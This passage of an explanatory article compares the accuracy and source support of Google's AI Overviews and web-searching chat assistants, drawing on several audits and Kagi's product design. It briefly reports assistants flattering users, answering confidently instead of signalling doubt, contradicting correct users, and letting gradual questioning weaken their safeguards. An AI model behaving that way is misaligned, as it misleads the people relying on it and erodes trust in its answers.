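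Real conversations could go better or worse than the simulated ones. A real user who sees a heavy laptop on the shortlist will probably object, which the simulated users didn't do. But Laban and colleagues made sure the simulated users had given enough information to solve the task by the end of every conversation, and real users often leave something out. Models have improved since these tests, so the exact scores are a poor guide to current products.

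### Kagi sells a tool it tells people to distrust

Critics also object that people trust a chat assistant's fluent, personal prose more than they should. Shah and Bender cite earlier research suggesting that people are more likely to trust a system that sounds conversational. Their most serious example, taken from other researchers, is a person on OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, who asks how many drinks they can have that evening. A confident wrong answer without a clear source could do immediate harm.

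Kagi takes this objection seriously and sells chat assistants anyway. It launched Kagi Assistant in 2024 and added two research tools on 20 November 2025. Quick Assistant is meant to answer in under five seconds. Research Assistant can take more than 20 seconds and runs several searches at once, in different languages if necessary.

The day before that launch, Kagi published *LLMs are bullshitters. But that doesn't mean they're not useful*, an essay by Matt Ranger, the company's head of machine learning. Ranger took the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued that a liar knows the truth and tries to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. Ranger argues that language models resemble bullshitters because they produce statistically likely text.

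Ranger's main example is an altered version of a well-known riddle whose original answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The alteration made that answer wrong, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it anyway and dismissed the new detail as a red herring. Ranger thinks training made this worse, because a model that has learned to correct users' mistakes can also "correct" a user who is right. Newer models may solve this riddle, but people will still find it hard to tell when a confident answer is wrong.

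Ranger nevertheless recommends using the models for tasks "where you can verify the output", where speed matters more than perfection, or where a mistake would do little harm. Kagi designed its assistants so that users can check their answers. Answers cite their sources and indicate how relevant each one was, and users can open the individual searches to see the results. Kagi also avoids the long reports that many rival research tools produce, because it thinks they are the wrong format for most questions.

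These features help with some claims more than others. The student can check a laptop's price and weight on the manufacturer's website in a minute, but checking that no better laptop exists for £650 would mean repeating the search, as with the list of Palo Alto chief executives. By Ranger's own test, a research assistant is safer for finding candidates than for ruling them out.

Ranger also argues that Quick Answer keeps people mentally engaged because they have to ask for it, but the essay offers no data. If this is right, it should also apply to a chat assistant that people open deliberately, although someone ten messages into a conversation may have stopped checking the answers. The argument applies less well to people who reach AI Mode through a box inside an AI Overview.

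The essay warns that companies may be tempted to encourage flattery, because users tend to rate agreeable models more highly and stay with them longer. Kagi avoids one conflict of interest by not selling advertising, but it still faces this temptation because it needs its subscribers to stay.

### Why not just use ChatGPT?

Many people already have a chatbot, and a search engine's version may add little. Kagi Assistant, for example, runs on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, which all offer their own chatbots. At launch, the assistant came only with Kagi's $25-a-month plan. ChatGPT and other chatbots can now search the web too, so web access alone no longer sets a search engine's assistant apart.

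Kagi replies that the search results given to the model matter. Its assistant uses Kagi's own ranking, including each user's personal settings, and the company says this filters out much of the spam. Kagi also found many SimpleQA questions on which the same model did better with Kagi Search than with other search engines, often because the relevant Wikipedia page ranked higher. Kagi was testing its own product, but the explanation is plausible because the quality of a grounded model's answers depends on the pages it receives.

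Subscribers also get several companies' models in one place and can switch between them mid-conversation. Kagi deletes conversations after 24 hours by default, and it doesn't use subscribers' data to train models. These are good reasons for someone who values privacy or wants to compare models, though they matter less to people who are happy with their current chatbot.

A chat assistant built into a search engine is also convenient when an ordinary search misses something, because the user can ask what is missing and then open the new sources in the same product. Willison quotes a researcher who uses language models as "secondary librarians" because they reliably find articles and papers that the researcher's first searches missed. The same researcher nevertheless distrusts the models and considers such searches dangerous.

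### Does chat take resources away from search?

The remaining objection is that Kagi puts too much effort into language models. A subscriber made this complaint in *A criticism of Kagi's LLMs*, a post on the company's feedback forum. The subscriber had paid for a search engine with customisable results, and found Quick Answer wrong more often than right. One person's experience can't establish an error rate, but the objection to Kagi's priorities would apply even if every answer were correct.

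Kagi says it still concentrates on core search and builds AI features on top of it. Its release notes offer some support for this. *Introducing Quick and Research assistants* also reported on SlopStop, a project to identify low-quality AI-generated pages in search results, which had received more than 3,000 user reports in about a week. Better search results also improve the assistant, so work on the two partly overlaps.

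The same notes show how much upkeep a chat product needs. Kagi retired ten models in that one update and fixed several problems with the Assistant's interface. It also planned to change a Quick Answer shortcut to open a conversation with Quick Assistant, so its summaries and chat were starting to merge, as Google's have. None of this shows how Kagi divides its staff or budget, but a small company has less room than Google to work on everything at once.

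Kagi limits the cost by reserving Research Assistant for its most expensive plan and counting its use against a fair-use policy. People who want the slower, costlier tool therefore pay more for it, which answers part of the subscriber's complaint. Kagi can't divide its developers' time as easily, because an engineer improving the Assistant isn't improving the ranking of links.

Chat may also reduce the income of the websites that search depends on. According to Communications of the ACM, AI search engines supplied 0.04% of publishers' referral traffic in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 85% from Google's traditional search. The figures come from TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for their content and so has an interest in the issue. They also partly reflect how many more people used Google, so they don't show how often a typical chat user visits a source. Still,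 if readers stop visiting review sites, those sites will have less money to test laptops, and both the search links and the chat assistant will have fewer reviews to use.

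## How accurate are AI summaries, and do their sources support them?

Judging an AI summary means checking both whether its answer is correct and whether the cited pages support it, because either can be true without the other.

Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, got Google to give a false answer that its source supported. He published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota and put himself at the top of its rankings. A day later, Google named him first among technology journalists known for competitive eating, and cited the championship. Google replied that most such examples come from searches people wouldn't really make, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Miami Herald. Unreliable pages are also a problem on more serious subjects. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*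 (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) describes research on searches for topics such as "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea that has attracted conspiracy theories.

Support matters even when the answer is right, because the links are the reader's main way of confirming it.

### A test with hard factual questions

The New York Times asked Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, to test whether AI Overviews are accurate and whether their sources support them. Oumi used SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions on which Kagi tested its assistants. It ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model handled the most complex questions, and repeated the test in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3.

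Oumi's software opened each search in a browser, expanded the summary, took a screenshot and downloaded the cited text. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared the summary's answer with the one in SimpleQA, and Oumi's model, HallOumi++, checked each sentence against the sources.

The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%. But among the correct answers, the share whose links didn't fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%. For every 1,000 answers, that works out as follows:

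| Per 1,000 answers | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | about 535 | about 400 |
| Correct but not fully supported | about 315 | about 510 |
| Wrong | 150 | 90 |

The first row is 63% of the 850 correct answers in October and 44% of the 910 in February. Oumi gives the February figure as 39%, close to the 40% here. The newer model gave 60 fewer wrong answers per 1,000, which made it better for someone who never opens a link, but checking every sentence became harder.

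A summary counts as "correct" if it gives the right answer to the question asked, but it is "fully supported" only if the sources back every claim in it. A summary that gives the right year for a museum's opening and adds an unsupported detail about the building is correct but not fully supported, even if its links confirm the year. The 56% figure therefore overstates how often the links fail to confirm the answer itself. The summary would still count as correct if the detail about the building were false, so the 91% figure may overstate how much of the text is true.

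The method probably also made the sources look less supportive than they were. Google's citations often link to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi analysed only summaries whose citations all did this. It compared each summary with those passages and the page titles and addresses. A claim counted as unsupported if its only support was elsewhere on the page, even though a reader who opened the page could have found it.

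Nobody outside Google knows why source support fell as accuracy rose. Oumi suggests that models trained to reason at length may add more unsupported material. Longer summaries would have the same effect, since each extra sentence could make a claim that the sources don't support.

### How strong are Google's objections?

Google said the study had "serious holes". Its spokesperson objected that the benchmark contains errors, that the study used one AI system to grade another, and that the questions don't resemble real searches.

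The last objection is the most persuasive. OpenAI's question writers had to find questions that made GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 give a false answer, so SimpleQA is harder than a random set of factual questions. Each question also needed a single indisputable answer that wouldn't change over time. That excludes advice, current events and anything on which sources reasonably disagree, where a summary can mislead without getting a fact wrong. The 91% figure could therefore be too low for everyday facts but too high for everyday searches as a whole. Maarten Sap, a language processing researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that the objection was "somewhat valid", but he approved of testing through the ordinary search page, the only route open to outside researchers.

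The benchmark contains errors, and Google prefers a corrected version that it built from about a quarter of the questions. Oumi responds that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about 3%. This is a reasonable defence of the overall findings, but a difference of 3 percentage points would be a third of a 9% error rate.

The objection to AI grading applies more to the support figures than to the accuracy figures. GPT-5 graded accuracy by comparing a short answer with a known one, which is fairly easy. Deciding whether a passage supports a sentence is harder, and Oumi used HallOumi++ for that. Oumi reports a hand check of 25 accurate summaries, in which HallOumi++ made no false-positive judgements and about 3% false-negative ones. The sample was small, and outsiders couldn't repeat the test with HallOumi++ because the company hadn't released it to the public.

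Oumi also has a commercial interest in the finding that summaries need better verification, because it sells the means to build verification tools. Its account of the study promotes its fact-checking model and offers new customers free credits. In the headline, Oumi puts the share of untrustworthy AI Overviews at 50%, although the figure was 61% by the company's own definition. Neither the commercial interest nor the discrepancy in the headline makes the measurements wrong.

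The article's best-known claim, that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, is much less reliable than the test itself. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour. A 9% error rate would mean about 51 million wrong answers an hour if every search produced a summary, or about 23 million if roughly 45% did. Both figures assume that Google is wrong as often on searches for the weather or a shop's opening hours as on trivia chosen to be difficult.

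### A test with trending searches

Xu and colleagues avoided the problem of artificial questions by using real trending searches. They checked whether the cited pages supported the summaries, but not whether the summaries were true. The searches, spread over 40 days, produced 7,583 summaries. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split these into single factual claims and compared 98,020 of the claims with the full text of the cited pages.

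| Result | Share of claims | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won an Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*, which a source states directly |
| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4% | The finishing time of the 2026 Oscars, which sources give only for 2025 or as a usual length |
| Sources conflict | 1.4% | *Good Grief* came out in 2024, which one source supports while another gives 2023 |
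| Contradicted | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon, though the cited text describes a loop around it |
| Not found | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are available on AXS, a ticket seller that no cited page mentions |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues counted as unsupported. For 4.1% of all claims, a source contradicted the claim or the sources disagreed with each other. The other 7.0% didn't appear in the sources' text, but they may still be true, as the claim about Coachella tickets could easily be. Contradicted claims are more worrying, because Google could have corrected the mistake using a page it cited.

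Better sources alone would not solve this. Xu and colleagues found that whether sources supported a claim was largely independent of how credible they were. That is plausible, because choosing a good page and representing it accurately are separate steps. The sources for the Artemis claim correctly described the flight as a loop, but the model described it as an orbit.

Support varied by subject and was highest for health, at 94.8% of claims, and politics, at 93.7%. Google may apply stricter standards to such topics, though the health figure comes from only 74 summaries.

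### How 11% of claims can affect more than half of summaries

Xu and colleagues found that sources failed to support 11% of claims, while Oumi found that even among correct answers, more than half lacked full support. Much of the difference is because Xu and colleagues counted individual claims and Oumi counted whole summaries.

If each claim has an 11% chance of being unsupported, it has an 89% chance of being supported. If the claims are also independent of one another, the chance that a summary with *n* claims contains at least one unsupported claim is:

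1 − 0.89ⁿ

If each claim in a summary has an 11% chance of being unsupported by the sources, independently of the others, a summary with six claims has about a 50% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. The summaries that Xu and colleagues checked had about 13 claims each, which raises the chance to 78%. So a low error rate per claim can still leave most summaries with something the sources don't support.

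The researchers found that 58.1% of the summaries had at least one unsupported claim, which is lower than the formula predicts. The other 41.9% were fully supported. Some of the gap arises because the summaries varied in length, and short ones are more likely to be fully supported. The rest is probably because errors cluster in certain summaries.

Errors can cluster in a summary when several claims depend on the same mistake. For the question about ibuprofen and cold remedies, a model that confuses a decongestant spray with a combined tablet may get the ingredients, dose and side effects all wrong. A summary based on one clear page about the right product may have no errors. In the audit, sources supported 93% of the claims in the median summary, but fewer than half of the claims in each of 205 summaries. A reader who finds one bad claim therefore has good reason to be more suspicious of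 the others.

Even when both studies count individual claims, their results differ. Oumi reported that sources supported 67% of claims, compared with 89% in the trending searches. Oumi used harder questions and checked short passages, while Xu and colleagues checked whole pages. If each summary contained 13 independent claims, a 67% support rate would leave fewer than one summary in 100 fully supported. In February, 44% of the correct SimpleQA summaries were fully supported, so the summaries must have been shorter or their unsupported claims concentrated in fewer of them. That 44% is close to the other audit's 41.9% partly by chance.

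### Where the checking could go wrong

An automated audit can wrongly count a claim as unsupported when the checker has no access to its source. Xu and colleagues did not download pages from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and several other social platforms, so a claim taken from a video would look unsupported. If every claim marked unsupported in summaries that cited these platforms were supported there, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. That is the most generous assumption possible, and many of those claims probably had no support anywhere.

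Some accurate claims also appeared unsupported because the source page changed before the software saved it. A summary might correctly report a temperature of 14 degrees, but the saved weather page could show 11. This was the main reason only 48.2% of claims in the climate category appeared to have support. Some accurate claims about school closures looked unsupported for similar reasons.

Other mistakes could hide bad claims. Two people examined how the software had split up 100 summaries and found that it had captured about 83% of the facts, so about a sixth were never checked. They also reviewed 100 of the checker's verdicts, 20 for each label, and found two that were too generous. One mistake among 20 "clearly supported" verdicts is a good result for a sample that size, but this label covers 85% of all the claims, so even a small error rate could conceal thousands of doubtful ones.

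About 5% to 11% is the fairest reading of the audit for trending searches, though the true figure may be higher.

### Are the cited websites better than the ordinary results?

The two largest studies of source quality reached opposite conclusions. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in AI Overviews were more credible on average than those on the first page of results. *The Rise of AI Search* found that AI Overviews cited significantly more low-credibility sites, and fewer high-credibility ones, than traditional results listed.

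Different ratings explain only part of this. *The Rise of AI Search* used Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that rates news and information sites, and combined its medium and low categories. Xu and colleagues used a continuous score built from several sets of expert and public ratings. When they repeated their analysis with a Media Bias/Fact Check scale, the cited sites still scored higher. A measure based on how news sites link to each other showed no significant difference.

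A bigger reason is what counts as the first page. The trending searches returned an average of about 32 links per page, and half of those links led to social platforms such as YouTube and Facebook, compared with 14% of the links in the summaries. Those platforms score poorly and pull down the average for the whole page. The comparison changes when it covers only the links near the top, where most people look:

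| Ordinary links included | Mean credibility of those links | Mean credibility of sites in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| First link only | 0.777 | 0.740 |
| First three | 0.753 | 0.736 |
| First five | 0.740 | 0.734 |
| First ten | 0.696 | 0.730 |
| Whole page | 0.618 | 0.728 |

The right-hand column varies slightly between rows because each row covers only searches with enough rated sites. The summary's sources are slightly less credible than the first search result, but much more credible than the whole page of results. The differences in the other comparisons are small.

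The studies also covered different searches. *The Rise of AI Search* used 11,372 queries, mostly from older collections of real questions, and gathered its results in 2024 and 2025. The trending searches were newer and mostly about sport and entertainment. Neither study could rate every site. Media Bias/Fact Check covered only 18.7% of the sites cited in AI Overviews and 20.8% of those in the traditional results, so the finding that summaries cite worse sources is based on about a fifth of the sites. The continuous score covered 60.4% of the links in the summaries and 48.6% of the ordinary links.

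The evidence doesn't show that AI Overviews generally use better or worse sources than ordinary search. For some subjects, it may matter more whether the summary shows any sources, because without them readers have nothing to check. *The Rise of AI Search* found references in 92% of AI answers on other subjects but in only 50% of those about Covid. By 2025, 66% of the Covid queries produced an AI answer, up from 1% a year earlier. The set contained only 74 Covid queries.

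### Health questions

Soon after their launch in 2024, AI Overviews included advice to glue cheese to pizza and to eat rocks for nutrients. Few readers would have followed that advice, but bad medical advice can sound reasonable.

The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reported that a Google AI summary had wrongly advised people with pancreatic cancer against eating fatty food. Specialists said that these patients should do the reverse, and that following the summary could make them more likely to die, according to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). Another summary listed the pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. The cancer charity Eve Appeal found that the same search produced different summaries with different sources when repeated, so a doctor who checked one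 answer couldn't be sure what the next patient would see.

According to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026), Google responded that the vast majority of AI Overviews were factual, that they were as accurate as featured snippets, and that many of the examples came from "incomplete screenshots". An investigation that looks for dangerous answers can show that they exist, but not how common they are. Gregory's follow-up, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, reported that Google also gave too little prominence to warnings that its medical answers might be wrong.

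*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* gives a better idea of frequency. It ran 1,508 baby-care and pregnancy queries in April 2025 and examined the 322 results pages that showed both an AI Overview and a featured snippet. The two answers were inconsistent on 32.3% of those pages. They directly contradicted each other, as with "safe" and "unsafe", on only 1.8% of pages. They gave conflicting numbers on 18.7%, and on the other 11.8% they differed on matters such as the seriousness of a risk or the age at which advice applies. Comparing only the highlighted text, which is what a hurried parent might read, raised the share of inconsistent pairs to 40.7%.

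The audit didn't establish which answer was right, but the conflicts allow a rough estimate of the error rate if Google is correct that the two features are equally accurate. Direct contradictions and conflicting numbers appeared on 20.5% of the pages. If at least one answer is wrong in each of those cases, and the errors divide equally, each feature is wrong on at least 10% of the pages. It may be too strict to assume that one answer must be wrong, because baby acne, for example, lasts longer in some babies than in others, and two sources can give different but defensible figures. Still, AI summaries may not be very accurate even if they match featured snippets.

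The summaries did better than the snippets in some respects. The researchers rated 96.6% of the summaries as highly relevant to the question, compared with 88.7% of the snippets. About 11% of the summaries advised consulting a professional, compared with 7% of the snippets. Neither figure is high, but many questions about babies don't need a doctor, and nobody has established how many answers should include this advice. Among the most frequently cited sites, which were rated manually, nearly half the citations from both features went to sites of medium or low credibility. The medium group included commercial health publishers, charities and Wikipedia, which makes this result less alarming.

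The audit also tested whether the wording of a question could slant the answer, a worry with the ibuprofen question. The researchers wrote neutral, positive and negative versions of the same questions, such as whether infants can have juice, whether it is safe, and whether it is unsafe. In the 118 cases where all three versions produced a summary, they found no evidence that the answers followed the slant of the question.

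Google's filtering seems to catch some of the worst answers. In the code of the results pages, the researchers found another 157 summaries that Google had generated but hidden from users. Of these, 16% had low relevance, compared with about 1% of the visible ones, and many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Where a featured snippet was also present, 31% of the hidden summaries agreed with it, compared with 67% of the visible ones. This is some of the best outside evidence that Google can tell a doubtful answer from a good one, which Kagi thought was out of reach in 2023. Still, about a third of the visible summaries that appeared with a featured snippet were inconsistent with it.

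### Compared with what?

People also make mistakes when they use ordinary links, so a 9% error rate is more usefully compared with theirs than with a perfect score. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that the SimpleQA test can't show whether people would have found better answers without the summary.

The reported mistakes suggest that accuracy depends on the search. When Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, the AI Overview replied that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death. A newspaper headline about his death appeared directly below. When someone asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the summary said there was no record of it but linked to a site that listed him as a member. In another test, the summary called the river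 west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, the Neuse, while a tourism website correctly identified it as the Little River. In all three cases, a person given only links could probably have found the right answer quickly.

Links would have helped less with the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The summary gave 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. Of the three cited pages, a Facebook post by Marley's daughter gave no date, a travel blog was inexact about it, and Wikipedia gave both years. A person reading the same pages could easily have chosen the wrong year. The reliable source was a newspaper report from the day after the opening, which a hurried searcher might not have found.

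Google's tests found that Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time on its own, and Google says that AI Overviews do better because they draw on search results. This supports giving the model a search engine, but it doesn't show that the person searching needs the model. Featured snippets are a closer comparison, but they are also direct answers that people may accept without opening a page. The person who answered all 56 of Kagi's questions in 2023 is also an imperfect comparison, because that person had unlimited time, which few people have when they search.

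A fair test would give two groups the same questions and the same amount of time, with ordinary links for one group and a summary above the links for the other. It would then score their final answers. If 15 out of 100 people went wrong with links and nine out of 100 went wrong with the summary, the summary would have helped overall, even if some of those nine would have been right without it. If only five went wrong with links, the same summary, with the same accuracy, would have done harm.

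Summaries and links also differ in who is responsible for mistakes. Google generates the text of an AI Overview, whereas a false statement on a linked page comes from the website that published it. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). Google could therefore be answerable for more mistakes when it shows summaries than when it shows links, even if the summaries contain fewer mistakes than people make when using links.

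## How accurate are chat assistants that search the web?

Chat assistants rarely get simple, settled facts wrong, but they do much worse on news, false rumours and requests to trace a source. Two tests in 2026 found that leading Western assistants failed to correct false political stories about a quarter of the time. The best-known older audits found problems in 45% and more than 60% of answers, but they used different tasks and models that are now out of date.

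### Tracing a quotation to its source

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, tested eight assistants in February 2025. Its researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave every assistant an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported that the assistants answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. The error rate was 37% for Perplexity and 94% for xAI's Grok 3.

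The researchers chose excerpts that brought up the original article in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. The test therefore shows that the assistants often failed at a task anyone could do by pasting a passage into Google. It doesn't show that links beat assistants in general, because this choice of excerpts guaranteed that links would do well.

Some failures were to be expected because some publishers blocked the assistants' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, but the assistants could still have declined to answer when they couldn't find an article. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 answers, and never declined to answer. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free ones but also more wrong answers, mainly because they declined less often. Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error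 pages, so users couldn't use them to check its answers.

### Answering questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which represents public broadcasters, ran a larger audit with the BBC. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants 30 common questions. They rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and editorialising. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025) reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, and 20% had a significant problem with accuracy.

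| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini's sourcing raised the overall figure a great deal. The other three assistants averaged about 34%. All four had significant accuracy problems at similar rates, in 18% to 22% of answers.

The question asked made a bigger difference to accuracy. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake. The toll had changed as rescuers found more victims, and the assistants often combined reports from different dates. In an answer to the BBC, Copilot cited a 2006 article as evidence that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

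The study's design may have made sourcing problems more common. Each question asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which few ordinary users do. The journalists also judged how assistants treated their own employers' work, and those employers were campaigning for more control over it. The journalists were expert enough to spot subtle distortions, but they may have judged them more strictly than other readers would.

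The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's sample with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. The drop in accuracy problems could be chance, since one round had 362 answers and the other had 237. The comparison may also understate the improvement, because the BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round and free versions in the second.

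### Newer results

The EBU was still citing its 2025 figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Other organisations have published newer tests, but none repeats the EBU's method.

In May 2026, Forum AI reported on answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to more than 3,100 questions. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) says that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The study also reported that 90% of election answers failed, but that figure combines accuracy with bias and the choice of sources. The 36% is more useful for judging factual accuracy, although it counts an answer with one wrong date the same as one that names the wrong winner.

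NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, tested assistants on false claims that favour China. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that ten Western assistants failed to debunk the claims 24% of the time.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact got more mixed results when it asked leading assistants the same 22 everyday civic questions daily for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found many reliable answers, and no assistant repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics. But some gave outdated rules as current or applied the rules of one part of the UK to all of it, mistakes that are easy to miss because the rules were once correct or are correct in part of the country.

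Published corrections don't always improve the answers. Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims about fake images and other online rumours both before and after the charity published fact checks on them.

### Different sources and different wording

Two systems can give equally accurate answers and still leave readers with different impressions. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested 11,000 real Google queries on GPT-4o-mini without web access, the same model with search, Perplexity, AI Overviews and ordinary Google search.

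| | Ordinary Google | AI Overviews | Perplexity | GPT with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations to encyclopedias and reference sites | 11.0% | 10.3% | 13.1% | 27.3% |
| Citations to news sites | 1.7% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 7.2% |
| Citations to social media and forums | 13.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Average answer length | – | 83 words | 190 words | 140 words |
| Tentative words per 100 | – | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

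AI Overviews shared 68% of their 100 most-cited sites with ordinary Google results, while GPT with search shared only 25%. Someone who asks whether a phone is worth buying might get owners' complaints from a forum in one place and a summary of reference articles in the other. Forums are good for learning about common faults but poor for checking the dose of a medicine, so the better source depends on the question.

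The researchers also counted tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". These made up 2.5% of the plain GPT model's text and 1.5% when it could search, a fall of 40%. But its answers grew from 87 words to 140, so the average answer had about two tentative words with or without search. The average AI Overview had fewer than one, and the average Perplexity answer had about four. The study's headline figure, a 60% drop in hedging, compares AI Overviews with the plain GPT model. Google and OpenAI use different models, so searching may not explain the whole gap.

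A model that has retrieved the answer from a reliable page should hedge less. Less hedging is a problem only if the answers are wrong or the sources are uncertain, and the study didn't check whether the answers were right. Words that express certainty, such as "always", also became rarer with search, but tentative words declined more.

Huang and colleagues measured how selectively the systems used their sources. They split answers to 1,100 queries per system into single facts and used another model to estimate how well each cited page supported each fact. The average page supported about 50% of an answer from GPT with search, 45% of an AI Overview and 33% of a Perplexity answer. Part of that difference arises because Perplexity cited more pages than GPT did, so each page was likely to support a smaller share of the answer.

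AI Overviews listed forums and social media but made little use of them. Those pages scored 22 percentage points below the average for sources in the same answer, while Wikipedia scored 5 points above it. In Perplexity's answers, Wikipedia scored nearly 10 points above average. Readers who see a Reddit link under an answer may therefore think the answer reflects people's experiences when most of it came from elsewhere. The systems also appeared to favour long pages, but most of that effect disappeared when the scores were calculated differently.

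### False premises, and true ones

People tell a chat assistant more than they type into a search box, so there are more false assumptions it can accept. Which?, a British consumer organisation, asked assistants a money question that deliberately misstated a tax allowance as £25,000. TechRound reported that two of them didn't correct the figure and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules. A search for the allowance would probably have turned up the correct figure, even for someone who believed the wrong one.

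An assistant that is too quick to contradict users makes the opposite mistake. When a Finnish broadcaster asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini answered that they hadn't been, and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. This resembles Ranger's riddle, in which a model "corrected" a user who was right.

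A chat assistant can wrongly deny that an event happened because it didn't search the web. Hours after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Wired asked ChatGPT about it, and it replied, "That didn't happen." When the Tow Center asked the same question two days after the raid, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) explains that searching takes time and computing power, so assistants use automated rules to decide which questions need it. Perplexity's answer to Wired also suggested that reports of the capture came from misinformation, which could lead a user to distrust accurate news.

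*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) describes a September 2025 experiment comparing a version of GPT-4o that always searched the web with one that chose when to search. On trending topics, the version that always searched covered 72% of the relevant points, compared with 51% for the other version and 67% for ordinary Google results. Shortly after the boxer Ricky Hatton died, the version that could choose reported that he was alive. Both versions correctly named all 249 capital cities in a test set, so searching made no difference to accuracy on facts that don't change.

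### Mistakes that last through a conversation

A wrong answer early in a chat can affect every later answer. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that Pope Francis was still pope, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. If the user had then asked how old the pope was and where he was born, the assistant might well have described Francis and cited pages that supported every word. An audit that compared those later replies with their sources would have found no errors.

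The same mistake is less likely to spread across separate searches, because each query brings up new results. The tests by Laban and colleagues suggest that the risk is substantial, though none of their tasks involved searching the web. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) also describes how three groups of researchers found that gradual or sympathetic questioning could weaken assistants' safeguards, so that a model that at first rejected a harmful idea could later give it some legitimacy. The questioners were looking for weaknesses, but an ordinary user who believes a conspiracy theory might press an assistant in a similar way.

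A follow-up question can also correct a mistake. Mike Caulfield, who researches digital literacy at the University of Washington, recommends asking an assistant to look at the evidence and sources again, because the second answer is usually better. This works best when the user does it before asking anything that builds on the first answer. If the assistant has named the wrong pope, for example, asking it to check who is pope before asking his age gives it a chance to search again rather than build on the mistake.

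### Answering when it would be better to decline

Assistants now refuse very few questions. In the EBU and BBC audit, they refused 17 of 3,113 (0.5%), compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. The same report cites NewsGuard's finding that assistants gave no answer to 31% of its prompts in August 2024 and to none a year later, after many had gained web search. NewsGuard thought this made them more likely to spread falsehoods during breaking news, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

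Refusing more questions wouldn't always make an assistant better, since one that declined every question about elections would make no mistakes but be useless to voters. It would often be better for the assistant to give the settled facts and say what is still unknown. After an earthquake, for example, it could give the latest official death toll, say when it was announced, and warn that the number will probably rise.

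AI summaries have an advantage over chat assistants here, because a search engine can leave the summary out and still show useful links. Google does this for some queries, and Microsoft's Bing does it often. People who open a chat assistant expect a written answer. AI Mode can show ordinary results instead, which could give it the same advantage if it can detect when its answers are weak.

### Why the figures can't rank summaries against chat

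The EBU and BBC's 45% is the share of answers with any significant problem, including missing context. Oumi's 9% error rate for AI Overviews is the share of trivia questions answered wrongly, and the 11% from Xu and colleagues is the share of single claims they found unsupported. Because these figures measure different things, they don't show that summaries are several times more accurate than chat assistants.

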